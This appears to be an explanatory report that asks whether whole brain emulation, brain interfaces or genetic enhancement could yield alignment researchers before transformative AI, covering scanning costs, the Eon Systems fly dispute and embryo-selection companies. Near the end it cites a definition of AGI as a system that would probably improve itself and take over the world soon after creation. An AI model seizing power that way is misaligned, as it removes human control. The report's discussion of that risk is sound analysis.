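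| Use | Lead time | Median wait of 4 years | Median wait of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset that monitors attention | 1 year | 84% | 95% |
| Implant for controlling a computer | 8 years | 25% | 67% |
| Link between two brains, 10,000 connections | 12 years | 13% | 55% |
| Links within one brain, a million connections | 25 years | 1% | 29% |

These are the chances that the device will exist in time. The chance that it will make anyone a better researcher is lower, and for the two kinds of link, nobody has enough evidence to quantify it.

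## Could emulated human brains do alignment research in time?

Unlike an implant, whole brain emulation could provide fast copies of a researcher. If a computer could run a faithful model of an alignment researcher's brain at five times normal speed, a laboratory could start several copies in the morning and have a week's work from each by evening.

Most plans for emulating human brains start from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to reproduce the original's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's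 style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there. This distinction matters for alignment research because the main reason to trust an emulated colleague is that it reaches its conclusions the way the original person would.

To build an emulation, researchers would have to preserve and scan a brain, learn how its neurons act and change, and then run the resulting model on a computer.

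### Scanning a brain

Technicians first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then slice the brain and photograph the slices. This destroys the brain. The pictures must be sharp enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses.

Electron microscopes can see synapses, but scanning a whole human brain with them would take about 190,000 years of microscope time, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to around twenty times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. The best version covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Another type of light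 microscope works 56 times as fast but is not yet sharp enough. If engineers could combine the two, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, for perhaps $4 billion. The memo presents these estimates as rough. Claude helped develop them and wrote most of the detailed appendices.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, checking one neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes in a fruit fly and can take more than 40 hours in a mouse. A Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts this work by a factor of about 80. In the largest human sample so far, checking took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, even with an 80-fold saving, a whole human brain would take almost two million years of full-time work, so the software has to improve until it needs hardly any checking. Many experts expect such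 software fairly soon.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The finished map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans*, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

One of the simplest models of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, makes it easier to see what is missing:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wᵢsᵢ

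V is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting level. Each incoming signal sᵢ arrives through a connection of strength wᵢ. Signals push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards rest at a speed set by τ. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A connectome shows which neurons are connected, and the number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates wᵢ. The connectome does not give τ or the threshold, and researchers have to infer from other evidence whether each connection excites or inhibits.

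Real neurons are much more complicated than this. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that their membranes contain many kinds of protein, probably including dozens that process signals in importantly different ways. A scan would therefore need to measure the density of each kind throughout the cell. Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy can use dyes to mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue, though each extra round of dyeing adds time and cost.

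Researchers could instead work out the missing numbers by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it behaved as they do. But nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts have covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. The worm is hard to record because it wriggles faster than tracking software can follow.

For people the gap is enormous. The largest recordings in mice sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons's target for a human brain is all 86 billion neurons, 200 times a second:

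(86,000,000,000 × 200) ÷ (1,000,000 × 20) = 860,000

So researchers would need 860,000 times as much data per second, from tissue that microscopes cannot see into without surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain infeasible in mammals. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying this knowledge to scans of larger brains. That could work well if the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron that each behave in a standard way, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

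### A model that cannot learn

Neurons also change with experience, over different lengths of time. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biologists have spent decades testing the equations that describe this response. Over a second or so, recent activity makes a synapse temporarily stronger or weaker. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Scientists understand each of these processes less well than the one before.

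Almost all brain models leave out the lasting changes that let a brain learn and form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that a person's emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The emulation could perhaps answer a question the person could have answered on the day of the scan. But it could not learn the results of a new experiment, or remember a flaw in the afternoon that it had found that morning.

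Language models have a similar limitation, since their parameters normally stay fixed during use, but they still do useful research because they can consult everything in the current conversation before producing each word. An emulation could keep notes, as people with severe amnesia do, but it would have to read them at roughly human speed and might forget the beginning of a long argument before reaching the end. Judging whether an AI is safe requires holding a large body of evidence in mind for weeks, so an emulation that cannot learn would be a poor overseer.

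Learning the rules by which synapses change is difficult because nobody can scan a synapse, let the brain learn something, and scan the same synapse again. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve each one at a chosen moment, and measure its molecules. The memo's estimate is $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, more than the scan itself.

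Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Researchers used around a hundred recordings to work out one well-known rule, which describes how the timing of two neurons' signals changes the synapse between them. But nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types. The rules are probably much the same in everyone, so researchers might have to do most of this work only once.

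### Worms, flies and mice

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons and the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, about ten times | About half | Crawl and respond to surroundings |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned, with checking under way | About 80% | Control eye movements, follow moving scenes |
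| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Reproduce a 230,000-neuron piece of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples, in patients | Run at full scale with guessed wiring |

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated a human brain with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation was a useful test of the hardware, but it did not reproduce anyone's mind. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. Each simulated neuron had perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

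The fruit fly is currently the most informative case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled its whole brain using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and the real connectome. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a living fly. This is good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about some simple reflexes. But the team silenced most of the virtual brain during this test, and the model, unlike a real fly, cannot learn.

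*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller built from the fly's connectome and trained to move a virtual body. In June 2026, *Nature* published a connectome that joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the neurons that drive each part of the body respond mainly to sensors in that part. A brain without its nerve cord therefore lacks much of what controls behaviour.

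### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that other researchers had built from scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands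 from the brain to the body and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies turn those instructions into leg movements.

The critics' main objection is that these controllers produce most of the behaviour seen in the video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that in a real fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon modelled none of them. A short program that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledges most of this in its technical post, which describes the visual activity on screen as somewhat "decorative" and says that the team chose some links between brain and body by hand. The post doesn't repeat the 91% figure or explain how it was measured.

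A group at the University of Washington made the point more vividly by training a virtual fly to walk with a worm's brain. *The digital sphinx* describes placing the worm's connectome between trainable networks, which learned to turn its activity into leg movements. The fly walked convincingly, although a worm has no legs. The group had begun the work before Eon's announcement. Eon had earlier approached two of the group's members about working together, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*.

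This experiment shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence of an accurate brain. The same caution applies to February's connectome controller, because its developers also trained it to move well. The experiment does not directly test Eon's fly, because Eon did not train a network to connect the brain to the legs in this way. The reviewers also wanted the group to test a randomly wired brain for comparison, and noted that a worm's circuits naturally produce rhythms, which are useful for walking.

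Eon's fly is therefore a useful piece of engineering that joins a real connectome to a body, but by the 2008 roadmap's definitions it is much closer to a simulation than an emulation. A better test would compare a model's internal activity with recordings from living flies, including in situations its builders had not prepared for. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on such tests. They would be even more necessary for an emulated person, who could sound sensible for some time before anyone noticed a problem.

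### When could it happen, and at what price?

Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million in funding. He puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and his error bars wide. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50.

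The price also assumes that scanning gets cheaper. The memo's $4 billion is for a scanning system nobody has built yet. At today's equipment costs, Schons's own extrapolation puts the cost of the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

His dates are for emulating a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or character. Such a brain would not know any alignment research and might not even be able to hold a conversation, since language and knowledge come from changes to a person's synapses over their lifetime. He gives no date for the further step of emulating a chosen researcher.

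If a usable human emulation is 22 years away, the rule for lead times puts its chance of arriving before transformative AI at about 2% if the median wait for transformative AI is four years, and 34% if it is 14 years. If emulation arrives 20 years late, those chances fall to less than 0.1% and about 13%, and it would need a pause in AI development lasting decades.

Some people have been much more hopeful. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a talk by Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome about the potential for uploading a human brain within five years. McIntyre thought scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

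#### After human-level AI

AI might bring the date forward. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve physical work on delicate tissue. In the memo's scenario, human-level AI arrives tomorrow and even more capable AI then takes over the analysis and planning. Three stages of developing emulation would still take time, mostly one after another.

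| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules from lab-grown neurons | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo rounds the most optimistic case to six months and says the work could easily take more than twelve. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, regardless of how capable the scientists are. Scanning a human brain in three months instead of a year would take four times as many microscopes, or about 64,000, and building them would itself be a large industrial project.

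A year is short compared with Schons's two decades, but it may still be too long. If ten years of AI progress can happen in six months, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, AI would be far beyond human ability by the time the first emulated researcher was running. Emulations would be useful only if people held AI near human level for a year or more during the scanning.

### What would an hour of emulated thought cost?

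The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI, at $2 an hour each:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

At normal speed, $40,000 buys one hour of an emulated person's thinking. At five times normal speed, which the memo treats as roughly the limit, it buys five hours at $8,000 each. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copied. By comparison, each automated researcher in Anthropic's August experiment used about $4 worth of Claude an hour.

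Memory determines the number of processors. The computer has to store the current state of every synapse, which takes about 20 bytes each:

170 trillion × 20 bytes ≈ 3.5 million gigabytes

One H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would fill more than 40,000 of them. The central estimate is lower because it assumes engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has tested that on a detailed brain model, and some of those synapses may store things the person knows. The price is about $80,000 an hour with no deletions and about $20,000 an hour with very heavy deletions.

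An even more important assumption is that the computer can skip inactive synapses. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, but a straightforward program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. That would take 400,000 to a million H100s and cost $0.8 to $2 million an hour. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives avoids nearly all this work. Programmers already do this in small simulations, but nobody has done it across thousands of processors, which would have to exchange signals constantly. Waiting for these signals was the main reason the Fudan model ran so slowly.

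Simpler neuron models would do little to reduce the number of processors needed. The memo's estimate uses neurons with five compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour. A single-compartment neuron needs roughly a hundredth of the computation, but the synapses would still take up the same memory. Schons, who assumes very simple neurons, also arrives at about 20,000 processors. Simpler neurons would, however, allow the emulation to run faster. Each step of the simulation covers a tenth of a millisecond, so a brain running at ten times biological speed must finish each step in 10 microseconds. Computing the detailed neurons alone takes 11 microseconds. Simpler neurons would remove that obstacle, but messages between processors would soon limit the speed instead.

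To reduce the price substantially, engineers would need a more compact description of the whole brain. In 2020 Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match what the brain does, roughly a thousandth of what the detailed model needs. If the number of processors fell in proportion, an hour of emulation would cost about $40, less than a researcher's wage. One way to make a more compact version is to train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. The network might match the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is much less certain to still think like them after a month of new experience. It would also be a simulation, like the model trained on a diary, so its users would not have the main reason for trusting an emulation.

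Newer processors hold more memory, up to 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, so an emulation would need fewer of them, but each costs more to rent. Prices will presumably keep falling, but that would make AI cheaper to run too.

### Would emulated researchers be worth having?

The most common argument for emulation is that an emulated person would be easier to trust than an AI. According to the Foresight workshop's summary, an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Developers have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour and internal workings, but they could choose to emulate someone whose honesty and judgement colleagues had observed for twenty years. A faithful copy would have the same character and expertise. Andregg similarly argues for uploading people in general, so that humans can keep up with AI while retaining their values and memories.

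If one emulated researcher spent a year mastering a difficult area, every later copy would start with that knowledge. A laboratory could also give two copies the same safety case, tell one that a trusted colleague wrote it and the other that an AI did, and see how much the label affected their judgement. This test wouldn't work on a single person, because they would remember the first reading.

However, copies of one person would share that person's blind spots. If the original overlooked an assumption behind ten safety papers, a hundred copies probably would too. The high price would also limit their numbers. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations at five times normal speed. These would do about as much thinking as 100 people, whom a research organisation could hire for much less.

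A faithful emulation would also be no smarter than the original. Running faster would let it read more and try more ideas, which is valuable when time is short, but might not give it insights the original could never have had. Strong enhancement would require modifying the emulated brain. Experiments would be easier than in a living person because researchers could restore a saved copy after a failure, but each failure might harm someone if emulations can suffer. And the more researchers changed the brain, the less they could rely on the original person's record to judge whether to trust it.

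#### Is the copy the same person?

Scanning destroys the brain, so the first candidates would have to be willing to die, or to have their brains preserved after a natural death. That considerably narrows the choice of researchers. The team also could not rescan a brain to measure something important that the first scan missed.

A copy could also differ from the original in ways that are hard to spot. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and lost sleep disrupts learning, all without rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be like a person on an unknown drug for months. It might pass every test in its first week and then gradually become careless, paranoid or easy to persuade. Checking for six months of such drift would take more than five weeks even at five times normal speed and cost about $35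 million.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the scan would make this worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that training on overall performance rewards any mechanism that performs well, whether or not human brains use it. The result could resemble a person for thirty seconds and then slowly become something else. Carlsmith counts an emulation as human labour only if it keeps the motives of the person it copies, and that would then be very hard to check.

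#### Compared with AI and with living people

The memo's author also doubts that emulations would be easier to trust than AI. Developers can already look inside language models to some extent, and they put great effort into training and testing them. They could also record everything in an emulated brain, but would have far less experience interpreting it. People are not always trustworthy either, and nobody has ever lived as one of several copies inside a computer, working for someone who could shut them off.

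These points are persuasive about routine research, most of which an AI would do at a tiny fraction of the price. They are less decisive about the final judgement of whether to trust that AI, because developers cannot settle this by asking another AI of the same kind, and $8,000 an hour is not much to pay for a few hundred hours of the right person's time. However, that person is usually alive and charges $200 an hour, so an emulation would be worth its price only when decisions come too fast for living people and finishing a five-week review in one week matters.

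Another suggestion is that AI developers could study an emulation as an example of human values. But one person's values are a small sample, and researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them.

### Would the research speed up dangerous AI?

Emulation research could do harm if AI developers used its discoveries before it produced a trustworthy emulation. The Foresight workshop's summary notes that people had raised this concern before 2023 without reaching a consensus.

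*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that scientists will learn how to reproduce parts of the brain, such as the rules by which neurons learn, before they can emulate a whole person. If those parts are powerful, AI companies will use them. By this argument, solving the whole problem would be very good for humanity, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range. Secrecy might prevent leaks, but it would be hard to maintain in a project that takes decades and employs thousands of people.

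Some kinds of emulation research are riskier than others. A reader who mostly agreed with the article made an exception for mapping whole-brain connectomes, and was especially enthusiastic about certain mapping projects. A connectome shows how neurons are connected, but it doesn't directly explain how the brain learns. The article's author finds this plausible. Unfortunately, an emulated researcher would need the learning rules most, and AI developers may also want them most.

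The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* thinks the danger is small, and estimates it for a $100 million investment by multiplying two shares:

speed-up = (share of AI progress due to neuroscience) × (project's share of relevant neuroscience)

Multiplying the central guesses of 3% and 7% gives 0.21%, or a little under one day for each year until human-level AI. Low guesses of 1% and 5% give about four hours, and high guesses of 10% each give about four days. The first share is small because most of the important advances in modern AI, including the transformer, owe little or nothing to neuroscience. Brain research did inspire the original idea of a neural network and an early design for recognising images, but those date from 1958 and 1989.

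The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that emulation research contributes to AI in proportion to its budget, like any other neuroscience, even though it aims to reproduce the processes that make brains intelligent. Some of its supporters want it to contribute more than that. Andregg lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one of the three benefits of emulation, alongside medicine and uploading. Second, it assumes a budget of $100 million, which would not pay for a human emulation. If emulation made up all of the relevant neuroscience, the same 3% would mean about 11 days a year, and the high guess of 10% would mean more than a month.

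A single breakthrough could matter more than these small, steady contributions. Suppose there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies an idea AI badly needs, and that the idea brings human-level AI forward by five years. The expected speed-up is then one year per decade, or 10%, which the memo describes as generous. This scenario would require AI to hit an obstacle that its own researchers could not overcome, and in 2026 there is little sign of one. On short timelines, neither the benefits of emulation nor its spillovers would have much time to appear. If AI progress does stall, emulation would have longer to succeed, but its partial results would also be most valuable to anyone trying to restart that progress.

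## Could genetic methods produce abler researchers in time?

Genetic methods can mostly work without anyone knowing how to improve a brain. Lack of that knowledge holds back drugs and interfaces, and without it an emulated brain would be no smarter than the original. People differ in ability partly because they inherited different genetic variants. Geneticists can find the variants that abler people tend to have, and parents can pass more of them to their children, without anyone understanding what each variant does in the brain. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls this copying nature's work.

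He also gives practical reasons. Biologists can test most of the laboratory steps in animals, whereas no animal experiment can show that an implant improves human reasoning. The same techniques would reduce the risk of disease, so parents and investors have reasons unrelated to AI to pay for them. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* lists two drawbacks: only future children can benefit, and developers cannot quickly test a method and adjust it based on the results.

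### Choosing the best of ten embryos

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants:

score = Σ bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and bᵢ is the estimated effect of each copy. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each effect is tiny. For example, a variant that makes people taller typically adds 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

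Benson-Tilsen uses a score that explains about 12% of the variation in IQ. Suppose a couple has ten embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and chooses the one with the highest score. Compared with a random choice, the expected gain is

1.54 × 0.35 × 0.71 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

- 1.54 is how far the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SD.
- 0.35 is the correlation between the score and IQ, the square root of 0.12.
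- 0.71 is the square root of one half. Siblings' scores have only half the variance of scores in the whole population, so there is less difference between embryos to exploit.
- 15 converts SD into IQ points.

Scores can also predict less well within families for a reason the 0.71 does not cover. In the general population, part of a score's predictive power comes from family circumstances. Parents with high-scoring genes may also provide more books or better schools, and prosperous groups may share variants that have no effect on ability. None of this helps in choosing between one couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that developers therefore need to test their scores on siblings. The American company Herasight tested 4,642 sibling pairs and found that its score's effect was 12% smaller within families. The same loss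 would reduce the gain of 5.7 points to 5.0.

The next table repeats the calculation, without that loss, for other numbers of embryos and better scores.

| Embryos | Score explains 12% | Score explains 19% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 12 points | 15 points | 20 points |

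The last column is close to the maximum that Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated for scores based on common variants. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would have gained about 3 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the maximum lower, at about 6 points, because a large study of siblings suggested that no such score could explain more than 14% of IQ differences within families. Herasight's score explains about 13% of differences on a reasoning test that takes a few minutes, and about 21% after correcting for the test's unreliability. The two maximums may therefore differ partly because short tests measure ability poorly.

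A gain of 5.7 points would move an average child to about the 65th percentile. Among 100,000 children, the same gain would raise the number with an IQ of 160 or more from about 3 to about 15. This enhancement is weak, and even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number. Porneso notes that embryo selection works poorly for infertile couples because they often have too few embryos to choose from.

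### What companies offer, and what geneticists think of it

Three American companies sell genetic scores for embryos. Orchid estimates only health risks, Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) gives prices of up to $50,000, plus the cost of IVF. By May the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

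In September Nucleus released a model that explains about 19% of cognitive differences within families. The company calculates that the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that parents would gain less than this, because hardly anyone would otherwise choose the lowest scorer. The gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula above gives. These figures come from models tested on adult siblings, and nobody has yet tracked how selected children turn out.

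That month an advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus is appealing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, and its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rules out using the screening to select non-medical traits. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the evidence is especially weak for complicated traits like IQ.

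Geneticists disagree, and some work for the companies. According to Turkheimer's *The New Eugenics Companies*, Alex Young and Tobias Wolfram lead Herasight, and Robert Plomin is a consultant to Nucleus. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what a score can predict for one couple with its average effect across many. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, the higher-scoring of two siblings would have the higher IQ only about 61% of the time with a score of this quality. That is a poor basis for promising a couple a clever child, but selecting by the score would still raise the average across thousands of families.

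Two other limits also affect the average. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and Herasight's score kept only 66% of its predictive strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children. The data also come from people who grew up decades ago. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score for education based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing today. A child conceived now will study in the 2040s, and nobody knows whether the same variants will matter as much then.

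### Could engineered genomes add 50 points?

Selection among embryos can use only the combinations of genes that happen to occur in them. Benson-Tilsen wants to make a cell with many more favourable variants and grow a child from it. He measures the effort by how many SD it adds to the polygenic score. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 1.1 SD, and he thinks laboratory methods could add 10. Rounding 12% down to one ninth, he calculates

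10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points.

He suggests three methods. Biologists could edit many variants in stem cells with CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at chosen places. They could assemble a genome from the highest-scoring chromosomes of several cells. Or they could repeatedly put cells through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, and keep the best results each time. He guesses that producing each genome by this last method would take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000, once biologists learn to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in the laboratory.

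If the estimate is right, children of average parents would have an average IQ of 150, and about a quarter would reach 160. This would be strong enhancement, but less than half of Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SD. With the same score, average parents would need 20 SD of selection for their typical child to reach that target. A score that explained 33% of the variation would reduce this to 12 SD.

The estimate depends on small effects continuing to add up far beyond anything geneticists have observed. Only about one person in 10²³ would score 10 SD above average by chance, so nobody like that has ever lived. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's work objects that genetics can't be extrapolated like physics, where a theory tested on Earth can be used to send a rocket to the Moon. In Benson-Tilsen's favour, about one person in 2,300 has an IQ 3.3 SD above average, so brains like those he hopes for already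 exist, even though the genomes he proposes do not. He also accepts that pushing any trait too far would be dangerous, and expects parents to stop after a few SD.

Another assumption is that the score reflects causes. Most variants in a score are in DNA with no known function, and many are only markers that people tend to inherit along with a variant that has an effect. Selecting a whole chromosome brings the causal variant along with the marker, but editing the marker alone would have no effect, so editing requires much better knowledge of which variants are causal. Both methods would lose part of the gain if some of the score's predictive power came from family circumstances. A 12% loss would reduce a gain of 50 points to 44, and a 50% loss would reduce it to 25.

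Harmful side effects would also grow with the score. Within the ordinary range, people with higher Herasight scores are slightly healthier by most measures. But if the score correlated at just 0.05 with the underlying risk of a disease that affects 1% of people, adding 10 SD to the score would raise that risk by half an SD. About 3.4% of the children would then get the disease. Engineers could also select against known risks, but not against those geneticists haven't found.

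The most immediate obstacle is that cells grown in a dish lack the right chemical marks on their DNA. These marks control which genes are active in eggs, sperm and early embryos, and scientists do not fully know what the correct pattern is or how to produce it. Benson-Tilsen calls producing it the main bottleneck, and until somebody solves it, the other steps may not lead to a healthy child.

Lab-grown eggs would also help ordinary selection by giving couples hundreds of embryos instead of ten. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight makes these eggs a priority. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, he says that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

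The law is also an obstacle. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Many other countries prohibit such pregnancies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Showing this would not justify adding hundreds of variants to a healthy embryo. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT, 2026) estimates that opinion is split roughly 45 to 55 on using such technology to prevent disease, and 30 to 70 on using it to raise intelligence.

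### Editing the brains of adults

Editing the brain cells of working researchers would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and the researchers could consent to the procedure. But the editing tools would have to get past the skull, the blood-brain barrier and the immune system, then reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Gene-editing tools can also damage DNA, and the risk grows with each edit. If a treatment made 500 edits in each cell, and each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, about 39% of the treated cells would be seriously damaged. These numbers are illustrative, but a large gain in intelligence would require many edits because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

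Even perfect edits would do less in an adult than in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes act only while the brain is developing. By adulthood the brain has also pruned many of its long-range connections, and some childhood periods of easy learning are over. Benson-Tilsen puts an optimistic ceiling on adult editing at 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be an enormous gain for someone who already works on alignment, but nobody has shown that adult editing can raise intelligence.

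Testing would be slow. In a 2026 *FAQ* on AI timelines, Benson-Tilsen explains that researchers might treat one volunteer, wait a year, and have only a single result. Volunteers also improve at intelligence tests with practice, which makes a real gain harder to detect. He expects adult methods to take decades without a very large investment, though he would consider leaving genetics to join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

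### Waiting for the children

Parents can select embryos now, but Benson-Tilsen thinks a child needs 15 to 20 years to become a researcher, citing John von Neumann, who was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. Critics estimate 20 to 25 years. Adding a year for IVF and pregnancy gives a lead time of 16 to 26 years. The table applies the rule for lead times, with guessed allowances of ten more years to develop engineered genomes and 20 years for adult editing.

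| Method | Lead time | Median wait of 4 years | Median wait of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 16 to 26 years | 1% to 6% | 28% to 45% |
| Adult gene editing | 20 years | 3% | 37% |
| Engineered genomes | 26 to 36 years | 0.2% to 1% | 17% to 28% |

The children would also have to want to do alignment research. Very few people go into the field, so the few hundred families who have used embryo scores so far may well produce no alignment researchers. Benson-Tilsen's answer is to enhance many more children. Millions of babies have been born through IVF, and he hopes that with enough enhanced children, some will also happen to have the wisdom, creativity and persistence that nobody knows how to select for.

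Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods would be "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. But he thinks nobody should be more than about 80% sure that it will come that soon. Under the lead-time rule, this means the median wait should be at least six and a half years, which is longer than Patel's or Kokotajlo's forecasts imply but well below Erdil's. He argues that today's AI mostly reproduces skills from human data, learns inefficiently and rarely produces good new concepts. AI's recent mathematical results are evidence against the first claim, but they bear less on the last, because famous problems can sometimes be solved without a new concept.

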